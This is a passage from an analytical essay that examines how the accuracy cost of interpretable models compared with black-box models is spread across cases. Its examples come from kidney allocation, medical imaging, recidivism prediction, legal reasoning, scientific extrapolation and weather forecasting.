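Testing many strata also produces false alarms. If there is no tax anywhere and a researcher tests 20 separate strata at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this across all comparisons, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out.

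### Weighting by frequency and stakes

Test sets seldom have the same mix of cases as real use. If the three strata in the invented example were equally common, the average tax would be 3.5 points instead of 1.7, even with the same two models.

Sun and colleagues measured how unevenly 25 popular benchmarks cover difficulty by rating their questions on a scale from 0 to 1. In ten benchmarks, questions would have to move by an average of at least 0.1 to be evenly spread across the scale. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.1 with no questions. A tax that fell only at difficulties within such a gap would not affect the benchmark score, however many times researchers ran the models.

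Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the most cautious target for someone who knows nothing about where the two models differ or which difficulties matter. But someone deploying a model usually knows something about frequency and stakes, and should use it. In the invented example, if an error on a hard case does five times as much harm as any other error, the hard cases account for 92% of the total harm. If an error on a routine case does ten times as much harm as any other error, the hard cases account for only 23%. The tax would then be largest in points on the hard cases but do most of its harm on the routine ones.

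Where possible, weights should be assigned to individual cases rather than whole strata. The average harm from an error in a stratum can understate the harm from the readable model's errors if that model tends to fail on the stratum's most dangerous cases.

### Splitting by dataset is not splitting by case

The benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 137 datasets for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two classes. It divides the first group into thirds and the second into halves by properties such as size, sparsity and how closely the data follow a straight line.

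When the task was to predict a number, the best method depended on the dataset in fairly predictable ways. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best overall. Linear models did worse when the relationship in the data was far from a straight line. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but was less competitive on larger ones, and longer searches did not help. Its formulas stayed short even with much more data, so the benchmark suggests that a strong preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. This fits the argument that a constraint reduces performance more when data are plentiful.

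On classification tasks, there was no stable ranking, and splitting the datasets by their properties hardly helped. In the benchmark, "interpretability tax" refers instead to the extra training time that some readable methods need.

None of this shows how the accuracy tax is distributed across cases. Even adding a black box to the benchmark would give only one accuracy gap per dataset. If every dataset had the same mix of cases as the invented example, the tax would be 1.7 points in each, and a split by dataset would make it look even, although 71% of it fell on 15% of the cases. A split by dataset could also make the tax look concentrated on hard cases when it isn't. If datasets with more hard cases had a larger tax, the cause might be something else about them, such as their size, and the extra errors might be on their routine cases.

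Splitting by dataset also leaves a small sample. *TabReliBench* (2026) points out that the datasets are the units in such an analysis, so the sample size is the number of datasets. Splitting 79 datasets in half leaves about 40 in each half, even if each dataset contains thousands of cases.

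## Where does the tax fall in medicine?

The most direct evidence from medicine is the kidney study that Pollack and colleagues released in October 2026. They ran readable models and a black-box model on the same 21,574 donated kidneys and reported the consequences of each model's errors separately for several groups.

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, a matching system ranks compatible patients, and a procurement organisation offers them the kidney in order. The kidney deteriorates during this process, and nearly 30% of kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation can skip ahead to someone likely to accept quickly, but this is unfair to higher-priority patients. Predicting which kidneys will be hard to place therefore helps. Pollack and colleagues count a kidney as easy to place if one of the first 100 patients on the list accepts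 it, which was true of 65.5% of the test kidneys.

They set the penalty for leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the normal list at 1 and the penalty for skipping the list with an easy-to-place kidney at 0.5. If p is the probability that a kidney is easy to place, keeping to the list has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and skipping it has an expected penalty of 0.5p. The best policy is therefore to skip the list whenever p is below 2/3, the point where the two are equal.

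### How the readable models decide

One readable model is a decision tree, which assigns each kidney to exactly one leaf. The other is a set of 80 rules that an algorithm picked from a random forest. For each leaf and each rule, Pollack and colleagues calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that are easy to place, using kidneys held out from training. A model certifies a decision only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. When a kidney matches several rules in the set, all of them must support the same decision. When it matches none, the rule set abstains.

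For example, both models certify skipping the list for low-quality kidneys with heavily scarred filters and damaged blood vessels, because at most about 7% of them are easy to place. Neither certifies a decision for one group of better kidneys with scar tissue between the filters. The tree's interval for that group runs from 49% to 71%, and no rule in the set covers it.

A combined system called the Arbitrator follows the readable models if they certify the same decision, or if one certifies a decision and the other abstains. It defers the remaining kidneys, which in practice would go to a human expert. The study used XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, in place of the expert. For the baseline, XGBoost decided every kidney on its own.

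| Who certified the decision | Kidneys | XGBoost cost | Arbitrator cost | Extra cost per kidney | Share of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 17,121 (79.4%) | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 35% |
| Tree only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 0.224 | 0.287 | 0.063 | 41% |
| Rule set only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 24% |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 1,393 (6.5%) | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 21,574 | 0.131 | 0.143 | 0.012 | |

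The last two columns are calculated from costs with four decimal places, and the shares are rounded. For the kidneys that only one model certified, the share comes to 65%, close to the two-thirds that Pollack and colleagues report:

(1,689 × 0.0628 + 1,371 × 0.0445) / 256 ≈ 0.65

Those kidneys make up 14.2% of the test set, so they bear more than four times their proportional share of the tax.

The tax also looks concentrated when measured by cost or by odds. The Arbitrator's cost is 4.8% higher than XGBoost's where both models certify, 28% higher where only the tree does and 20% higher where only the rule set does. XGBoost's odds of being right are 1.03, 1.48 and 1.22 times the Arbitrator's in the same three groups. If ceiling and floor effects alone explained the concentration, this odds ratio would be roughly constant across the groups.

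Pooling is a more likely explanation. XGBoost beats the rules, so it must be finding differences between kidneys that the rules treat alike. The set of 80 rules also seems to leave out some of the less common combinations of features, since about two-thirds of the kidneys that only the tree certified match no usable rule. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the outcomes of singly certified kidneys may be more random, since XGBoost is right on only about 66% of them, compared with 70% of the deferred kidneys and 85% of the doubly certified ones. But randomness hurts every model, so it can't explain XGBoost's advantage over the rules.

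XGBoost decided the deferred kidneys in both systems, so they have no readable-model score and their tax is zero by design. The average therefore understates what a fully readable system would lose. When the tree decided every kidney alone, its average cost was 0.151, which is 0.020 more than XGBoost's. The Arbitrator's average cost was 0.012 more than XGBoost's.

### Are the costly kidneys hard, or valuable?

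Doctors summarise a kidney's quality with the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which runs from 0% for the best kidneys to 100% for the worst. The readable models agreed on a certified decision for 93.7% of kidneys with an index of 20% or less, and for 94.9% of those above 85%. They agreed on fewer than half of the kidneys between 60% and 70%. Good kidneys are usually easy to place and bad ones hard, while those in the middle could go either way. This breakdown counts certified decisions, not costs, so we can only infer that the tax peaks in the middle.

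*A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions of prolonged ventilation after heart surgery and of death within ten years. Patients whose predictions required more than half of the available measurements tended to have risk scores near the decision threshold. This suggests that middle-risk cases are difficult beyond kidney patients, though the paper doesn't compare readable models with black boxes.

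Some of the concentration in the kidney study may come from sorting kidneys by the readable models' confidence. A rule that groups dissimilar kidneys is more likely to have an interval near 2/3, so this sorting partly selects kidneys that the readable models handle poorly. Sorting by XGBoost's confidence might have picked out different kidneys, with a smaller tax.

Pollack and colleagues also report results for overlapping groups defined by quality and outcome. The percentages below are the share of each group that a system decided correctly.

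| Group | Kidneys | XGBoost | Arbitrator | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to place | 14,127 | 83.5% | 83.0% | 0.5 |
| Hard to place | 7,447 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 2.9 |
| Hard to place, index below 85% | 4,944 | 66.7% | 62.1% | 4.7 |
| Discarded, index below 85% | 2,738 | 75.9% | 70.1% | 5.8 |

The Arbitrator did slightly worse than XGBoost on both hard-to-place and easy kidneys. This matters because grouping by outcome can mislead: a system that only skipped the list less often would do worse on the hard kidneys but better on the easy ones. The tax is largest in the last row, where there was the most to gain, because these kidneys went to waste even though they were good enough for many patients to have used them. XGBoost flagged 159 more of them than the Arbitrator did. This is probably the study's best evidence that the tax falls on valuable cases, although a flagged kidney might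 still have gone unused.

All of these scores measure agreement with what happened in the past. A kidney counts as hard to place if the first 100 patients or their doctors passed it over, even if they were wrong. The labels are also partly guesswork, because for 23% of donors the records listed one early acceptance but not which kidney it was for. For these donors, Pollack and colleagues counted both kidneys as easy to place if both were eventually transplanted.

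They also had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 of the readable models' rules with medical research. The agent proposed reversing eight, all of which recommended skipping the list. One applies to fairly good kidneys from donors who did not die from lack of oxygen but had high creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys are injured. Recent studies suggest that such an injury need not shorten the life of the transplant. If so, a model that predicts doctors' past reluctance more accurately doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

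The agent's review was exploratory, and no clinician had validated it. Applied to individual kidneys, it would have sent 32% of the singly certified ones back for further review, compared with 10% of the doubly certified ones. So the measured tax is largest on the kidneys whose rules, and perhaps historical labels, are most open to question.

### Splits by diagnosis, age and race

Most other clinical comparisons report only an average. For example, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found that a readable score for hospital patients' risk of falling did better than the tool in use but worse than XGBoost. Two studies split the gap by patient group, but they measure it with the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Because the AUC compares pairs of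 patients, the gaps in separate groups don't add up to the overall gap, so we can see where the gap is wider but not what share of the tax falls on each group.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared a random forest with logistic regression, which is readable because it gives each feature a single weight. Both models predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from 15 features. The overall AUC was 0.802 for the forest and 0.753 for logistic regression. In nine of 158 patient groups, the gap between the models was distinguishable from a limit that Adu Bonsu set in advance. Eight of those groups consisted of patients with heart conditions, and the ninth consisted of patients under 40 with no other recorded illnesses.

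The difference matters most for the heart patients at greatest risk. Of the tenth of patients that the forest ranked highest, 54% died, compared with 40% of the tenth that logistic regression ranked highest. With 339 patients in each group, that is about 184 deaths against 137. If a hospital gave extra attention to the top tenth, using the forest would help it reach more of the patients who were going to die.

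However, only one of the nine groups, heart patients as a whole, had enough data to detect a meaningful gap. The ranking of groups was also unstable. Adu Bonsu ranked them on one part of the data by an index that combines the gap with the death rate, and on another part by the gap alone. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) adds that which patients seem badly served depends on the performance measure.

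Logistic regression may also understate how well readable models can perform. It assumes that the log-odds of death change linearly with each measurement, but a points card does not make that assumption. Zhu and colleagues' cards performed nearly as well as a random forest on a similar task, so some of the gap in Adu Bonsu's study could be due to the choice of logistic regression rather than to readability itself.

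The two models in the mammography comparison are more closely matched. Mirai is a black box that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (*AsymMirai*, 2024) found that Mirai always predicted low risk when they replaced one breast's image with a mirror image of the other, which showed that it relies on differences between the two breasts. They kept Mirai's image-processing network and replaced the rest with a simple calculation that finds where the left and right breasts differ most. The resulting model, AsymMirai, can show a doctor the exact area behind its score. The table gives the *AsymMirai* results for five-year risk.

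| Patients | Mirai AUC | AsymMirai AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Under 50 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 50–70 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Over 70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| African American | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| White | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

There is no clear link between difficulty and the tax. Mirai performs worse on African American patients than on white patients, and the tax is larger for them. But it performs worst on women under 50, for whom there is almost no tax. The age pattern changes with the time horizon. For one-year risk, the tax is 0.04 for women under 50 and disappears for women over 70. Donnelly and colleagues tested for a tax within each group, but not whether it differed between groups.

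The racial difference could reflect a tax on atypical cases. Less than 4% of the data used to train Mirai's image network came from African American patients, compared with 42% of the data in this study. But both models use that network, so any weakness in it affects both. *Mammo-FM* (2025) argues that the shared network limited both models and rebuilds each on a stronger one. The gap between the original models therefore measures the performance lost by making only the final stage interpretable.

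AsymMirai's best score was an AUC of 0.92 for three-year risk, among patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings. This was a very low-risk group, in which only five of 549 patients developed cancer, so the score is weak evidence that readable reasoning helps identify the cases where a model can be trusted. There is also no Mirai score for the same patients, so we can't tell whether there was a tax.

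### Images with named findings

In some recent imaging studies, the average tax is zero or negative. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) trains a network to detect 11 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a mass. A second stage then infers which diseases best explain the findings, using only links between the two that a radiologist considers plausible. The full model's AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.683 for a network of the same type that went directly from image to diagnosis.

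The two models learned from different information, though. The readable model's training data included labels for the 11 findings, taken from radiologists' reports, while the black box learned only from the diagnoses. Two readable models with the same detector of findings make a cleaner comparison. The one limited to the radiologist's links scored 0.797, and one free to learn any link from the data scored 0.763. This supports the argument that a constraint can carry useful knowledge, but it doesn't measure a tax. The scores also give each diagnosis equal weight, so they could hide a loss on one of them.

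*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* reports a similar result, also as an average. A model that used pathologists' own terms to mark cancerous patterns matched the experts' markings slightly better than one trained to mark the patterns directly (an overlap of 0.713 against 0.691, where 1 is a perfect match).

Eye screening provides better evidence on hard cases. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina. The paper's readable network divides a photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each for signs of disease and averages the scores. It performed about as well as a standard black box, both on images like its training data and on ten datasets from other sources. The task included mild disease, which even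 experienced ophthalmologists find hard to detect.

The constraint may reduce performance only slightly here because the early signs of retinopathy, though tiny and therefore hard to spot, are local. A model that looks at one patch at a time can still find them. A disease that showed only in the relationship between distant parts of the eye would be a harder test for this design.

Djoumessi and colleagues also asked six ophthalmologists to judge images with and without the network's help. When the network highlighted suspicious areas, the doctors' accuracy on mild disease improved by 17.5%. Comparing models alone would miss this benefit of readability on hard cases. But the study did not give doctors a black box's advice, so it can't show which kind of model would help them more.

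Concept-based models may be less reliable on images unlike their training data. An expert can try to help by correcting the model's findings before it makes a diagnosis, but *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that such corrections do not consistently improve performance on unfamiliar medical images. The tax could therefore be higher on atypical images than on average, though measuring it would require running a black-box model on the same images.

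### When a dangerous rule improves the score

The best-known case of readability helping high-risk patients dates from the 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

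A system that learned readable rules, but was less accurate than neural networks, found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Using the rule to decide who should go home would have put these patients in danger. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

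By 2015, that sacrifice was no longer necessary on the project's other dataset, which covered 14,199 patients. Caruana and colleagues used a model that, like an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for each feature. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846 and boosted trees' 0.849. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but a doctor could see this on a graph and redraw or delete the curve.

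Such a repair can make the measured tax misleading. If the test patients received the same care as the training patients, the asthma rule improves a model's score. Deleting it would make the readable model score lower than a black box that kept the rule, and the drop in score would come from asthmatic patients, who are at high risk without intensive care. The tax would then appear concentrated on high-stakes cases because the readable model had become safer for them. The kidney study has a similar problem wherever past refusals were mistaken.

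A readable model can still miss dangerous patterns. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the pneumonia work, Caruana explains that chest pain and heart disease also looked protective in the data. The rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about either, so nobody noticed the pattern until the newer model showed it.

A further risk is that a readable model trained to copy a black box may faithfully reproduce its shortcuts instead of exposing them. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds concept-based models this way, warns of this risk. An AI agent also names the concepts, so a shortcut could get a medically plausible label unless a person checks it.

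## Where does the tax fall in law?

AI systems are used in law both to predict whether a person will commit another crime and to work out what the law requires in a particular dispute. Researchers have often compared readable models with black boxes on the first task, though mostly by average performance. A fair comparison is harder to define for the second task, because courts are expected to give reasons for their decisions.

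### Three rules against COMPAS

Much of the debate about predicting reoffending concerns the proprietary tool COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared it with short rule lists on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. About 46% of them faced a new charge within two years. A typical list predicted a new charge for three groups:

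- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rule lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of people in held-out data, and COMPAS did so for 66.0%. Predicting that nobody would face a new charge would have been correct for 54%. Eight other methods, including random forests, did about as well as the rule lists, with no statistically significant differences. Dressel and Farid similarly found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that a linear model with two features nearly matched COMPAS.

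These averages don't show who bears the errors. Angelino and colleagues broke the errors down by race, but not by risk level or difficulty. Both methods wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants, and wrongly predicted no new charge more often for white defendants.

COMPAS may also be a poor stand-in for the best black box. Dressel and Farid describe it as having 137 features, but equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the vast majority of these play no part in predicting risk. A secret formula can be simple, so matching the accuracy of COMPAS suggests that secrecy doesn't improve accuracy, but gives little evidence of how well a more flexible model could predict.

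### A quarter of a million records

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a more demanding comparison of how well XGBoost, explainable boosting machines and small points tables predict six kinds of new conviction, using 250,778 records from Kentucky.

Their points table for predicting any new conviction within two years uses only the number of prior arrests that led to a conviction. A person gets one point for having at least two such arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five. The four possible totals correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. An 18-year-old and a 60-year-old with no prior arrests both get 12%, and this kind of pooling could produce an uneven tax.

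The table below gives the gap between XGBoost and each readable model, in hundredths of AUC.

| New conviction within two years | Share of people | XGBoost AUC | Gap to boosting machine | Gap to points table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20.4% | 0.759 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Misdemeanour | 15.6% | 0.744 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Felony | 9.6% | 0.784 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Drug | 8.7% | 0.749 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Property | 3.9% | 0.806 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
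| Violent | 3.4% | 0.784 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that using the best readable models causes no practical loss. The loss is small but probably real, since XGBoost came first on all six of these tasks and on all six versions with a six-month limit. The points tables lose considerably more.

The tax is no larger for violent crime, where a missed prediction does the most harm. With the six-month limit, the gap between XGBoost and the best readable model was smallest for violent crime, at 0.4. But each row of the table is a separate prediction task about the same people, so the tax could be similar across rows and still be larger for some people than for others.

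Wang and colleagues also used 1,954 records from Broward County, where the boosting machine beat XGBoost on four of the six two-year tasks. This fits the expectation that the tax is smaller when data are scarce, though the two places differ in many other ways.

### Small groups and unfamiliar places

Wang and colleagues break down their Kentucky results by race and sex only for the readable models. One of these, the boosting machine, nearly matches XGBoost overall, so its lead over the points table roughly shows how much the simplest model loses. In predicting any new conviction within two years, that lead was 0.037 AUC for African-American defendants, 0.043 for white defendants and 0.076 for everyone else. For violent crime, the figures were 0.031, 0.034 and 0.086.

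The last group combined several races and made up 2.5% of the sample, or about 6,200 people. The result is consistent with a tax on atypical cases, because a model with three yes-or-no questions can capture few patterns specific to a small group. However, if this group had the average rate of violent reconviction, only about 210 people in it would have been reconvicted of a violent crime, so the violent-crime figure is very uncertain. XGBoost might also do worse than the boosting machine on this group.

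Training models in one place and using them in the other also tests them on unfamiliar cases. The table shows the gaps averaged over the six two-year tasks, again in hundredths of AUC. A negative number means the readable model did better than XGBoost.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gap to boosting machine | Gap to points table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward | Broward | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Broward | Kentucky | −1.3 | 4.7 |
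| Kentucky | Kentucky | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Kentucky | Broward | 0.7 | 2.8 |

On average, every kind of model did worse when trained elsewhere than when trained where it was tested. In Kentucky, the boosting machine lost less from being trained elsewhere than XGBoost did (0.068 AUC against 0.089), but in Broward it lost slightly more (0.053 against 0.046). The points table fell further behind XGBoost in Kentucky but narrowed the gap slightly in Broward. So an unfamiliar population does not consistently raise the tax here, and the effect depends on which readable model is used and where it is tested. The two datasets also define reoffending differently, since the Broward data count new charges and the Kentucky data count only those that led to a conviction.

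None of these studies breaks down the gap between readable and black-box models by a person's level of risk. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a review, suggests that black boxes may show promise for identifying high-risk individuals. This would fit Bell and colleagues' finding that black boxes did better among top-ranked cases.

A black box may find more of the cases that matter only because it flags more people. Angelino and colleagues also predicted which people searched by New York police would be carrying a weapon. About 5% of those searched were. Three methods, including a boosted black box, found the largest share of the weapons, but they also flagged the largest share of unarmed people. A rule list with a lower threshold might have done the same. To measure a tax on the armed cases, we would have to compare the methods at the same false positive rate.

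### Good enough, or just unpredictable?

More recent data give a similar average. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia and tested its models on everyone released in 2019, with five years of follow-up. A readable scoring system and CatBoost, a black box, both reached about 70% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people who reoffended and on people who didn't.

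A small gap could mean that readable models capture everything useful in the data, but their predictions may still be poor. If reoffending depends largely on later events, the argument about noisy outcomes applies, and all models will have the same limit on accuracy. A system that is wrong about three people in ten may be the best available and still be a poor basis for keeping someone in prison.

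But some of the difficulty comes from missing information. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) gave a logistic regression ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. This hardly changed its accuracy on yes-or-no predictions but improved its ranking of people by risk. Very few people in those datasets had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was almost always "no", with or without the extra facts.

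Accuracy can hide a difference between models that matters to a court deciding whom to supervise. For violent rearrest in Broward County, COMPAS and a logistic regression were both 89% accurate, but predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been about as accurate. The problem is milder in Angelino and colleagues' comparison, because nearly half of the people in it faced a new charge.

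The evidence supports using readable models with the short lists of facts in these datasets. It doesn't show that readable models would predict as well as black boxes if courts had much richer records, such as years of notes from probation officers. More information would make less of the outcome look random, and could give a black box more patterns to find.

The choice between equally accurate models can still matter to individuals. Singh and Castillo found many scoring systems with similar accuracy, and these systems agreed about individuals much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. When the systems disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest predicted risk. But all of these systems are readable, so we can't infer from their agreement whether CatBoost errs on the same people.

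### What lawyers mean by a hard case

The reoffending studies don't test legal reasoning, where "hard" has a different meaning. Lawyers call a case hard when the settled rules don't clearly determine the answer. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to a family car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle. A tax calculation with 40 steps may be hard for a language model without raising any legal question.

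The tax is difficult to define in contested cases because legal philosophers disagree about whether those cases have right answers. H. L. A. Hart thought that judges have to use discretion when the rules don't settle a case. If so, a contested case may have no single right answer. Ronald Dworkin replied that legal principles usually determine an answer, even when good lawyers disagree about it. In practice, a benchmark built from past judgments measures agreement with the judges who decided those cases. A constrained system that agrees with them less often may be worse at law, or it may weigh the principles differently.

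Decided cases are also an unusual sample of disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when both sides expect the same result, which leaves the uncertain disputes for trial. Suppose 900 of 1,000 disputes are clear and 100 are close, and 2% of the clear ones and half of the close ones reach judgment. The court then decides 18 clear cases and 50 close ones, so close cases make up 10% of disputes but 74% of judgments. If the tax is 1 point on clear cases and 10 points on close ones, it averages 1.9 points over all disputes and 7.6 over judgments.

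A benchmark of judgments would therefore overstate the tax for a system that advises the public, because most of the public's questions may be routine. Appealed cases are selected further, because people seldom pay to appeal a case they expect to lose. But some litigated cases aren't close, since a company may fight a weak case when the stakes are high or when it wants a precedent.

A useful experiment would ask a language model the same questions twice, once letting it answer freely and once requiring it to cite authorities that a checker could confirm exist and support the answer. Lawyers would sort the questions beforehand by jurisdiction and by whether they are settled, contested or new. The new questions would have to postdate the model's training so that it could not recall the results. The questions should also leave out the court's account of the facts, because the judge wrote it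 knowing the outcome and may have emphasised the facts that support it.

The tax might be small on settled questions, where a statute or precedent gives the answer and finding it may even prevent mistakes. It could be large on new questions, because no existing authority settles them and a strict checker would reject an argument by analogy. This is a prediction from how legal authority works, not a measured result. A checker that accepted well-argued analogies could make the tax much smaller, but would be harder to build.

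### Is an unexplained answer worth less?

Another argument is that accuracy is the wrong measure, because reasons are part of what a court produces. The losing side learns from them why it lost and what it could appeal against, and other people learn how courts will treat similar disputes. On this view, a more accurate black box may still produce something less valuable, because it gives no reasons.

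In the hard cases of the earlier invented example, the black box was right 80% of the time and the readable model 72%. Suppose a correct answer with reasons is worth 1, a correct answer without reasons is worth w, and a wrong answer is worth 0. The black box is then better only if 0.80w is more than 0.72, so w must be above 0.9. If reasons account for more than a tenth of the value of a correct judgment, the readable model is better despite the 8-point tax. Reasons may well be worth more than that in hard cases, because these set the precedents that later courts follow.

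One could reply that accuracy matters most to the person being judged, because an explanation is little comfort to someone wrongly sent to prison. Suppose a wrong answer is worth −5 instead of 0. The readable model's average value is then 0.72 − 5 × 0.28 = −0.68, and the black box's is 0.80w − 5 × 0.20. The black box is better whenever w is above 0.4, so the readable model's extra errors matter much more than before.

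But reasons can also help to correct errors. If appeal courts used them to reverse three in ten of the readable model's mistakes, its final error rate would fall from 28% to just under 20%. That would be slightly lower than the black box's rate, if nobody could detect the black box's mistakes. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often people use reasons to catch errors, which we can't measure by comparing models alone.

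The argument is weaker for reoffending scores, because a judge still makes the decision and can explain it, though a judge who relies on a secret score can't fully explain its role. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* argues that transparency lets defendants and the public scrutinise the methods and calculations. This scrutiny can help defendants find mistakes. Angelino and colleagues note that even a public score with nine factors has been miscalculated in serious criminal trials.

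Readable scores might also reduce the tax in unusual cases, but only if judges adjust the scores well. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge could subtract three points for drug treatment to offset four points for past drug arrests, even if treatment isn't in the database. Lin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that judges would adjust well, since people in their experiments ranked defendants little or no better when they had extra facts. But those people were online volunteers paid for accuracy, and they weren't adjusting a score.

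## Where does the tax fall in science and mathematics?

Scientists can choose which cases to leave out of a model's training data, so they can test directly whether a constraint helps or hurts on unfamiliar cases. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) tested this on nine datasets. Six concerned materials and chemicals, with targets such as concrete strength and the melting points of compounds. The other three concerned fish, abalone and aerofoil noise.

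### Predicting outside the training data

To test interpolation, Muckley and colleagues split each dataset at random, so most test cases had close neighbours in the training data. To test extrapolation, they used an algorithm to group cases with similar inputs into three to ten clusters, then assigned each whole cluster to the training set, the test set or a third set for choosing features. They made ten splits of each kind for every dataset.

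The readable model was a straight line based on a single feature. To find that feature, they generated 500,000 candidates by raising the original inputs to various powers or taking logarithms, then multiplying a few of the results together. They kept the candidate that correlated best with the target. One of the features for concrete was:

√cement × age^(1/4) / (√(fine aggregate) × water^(3/2))

An engineer can see from this that concrete gets stronger with age and more cement, and weaker with more water. The black-box models, a random forest and a small neural network, used all the original inputs.

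The table shows the median error divided by the standard deviation of the true values. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts the test set's average scores 1.

| Test | Linear model | Black boxes | Tax | Splits where the linear model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 13% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 | about 40% |

This comparison directly measures the tax on typical and atypical cases, and the tax is much smaller on the atypical ones. Both kinds of model had higher error on the atypical cases, and the black boxes' error more than doubled. Part of the change may therefore be a floor effect, since the black boxes had less of an advantage left to lose.

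A floor can't explain all of it, because the linear models almost always extrapolated better than the black boxes on two datasets, fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules. These were also the datasets where a single feature tracked the target most closely. This fits the earlier argument that a constraint helps a model extrapolate when it matches a relationship that still holds outside the training data.

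The comparison probably favors the linear models, though. Muckley and colleagues chose each linear feature using the third set, which the black boxes were not given. In the extrapolation test, this set came from different clusters, so it gave the linear models information about an extra region of the data. When the black boxes also received the engineered feature, their extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases. Muckley and colleagues also deliberately ran the black boxes with default settings, because tuning often improves interpolation but may worsen extrapolation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a carefully tuned black box would have done.

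Some of the linear models are also hard to understand. One feature for predicting the electronic properties of crystals includes an average electron count raised to the fourth power and the cube of a ratio between three other averages. The formula fits on one line, but a chemist might struggle to explain why it should be true.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a much larger test of whether constraints help on unfamiliar cases. A conventional forecasting model solves equations that describe how the atmosphere moves and exchanges heat. Most AI weather models instead learn patterns from decades of past weather, without built-in physics.

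Although the physical model is constrained by mechanism, it isn't easy to interpret. A meteorologist can understand each equation, but nobody can follow by hand a simulation that applies them across the globe. The gap between the two kinds of model is therefore not strictly an interpretability tax, but it can still show whether a constraint based on knowledge helps in new weather conditions.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a location went beyond anything seen there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345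 wind records.

Across all days, every AI model beat HRES on wind, and all except Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). On record-breaking weather, HRES beat every AI model at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their predictions were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. On this evidence, HRES's physical constraint reduces accuracy on ordinary days but improves it on unprecedented ones, so its tax on atypical cases is negative.

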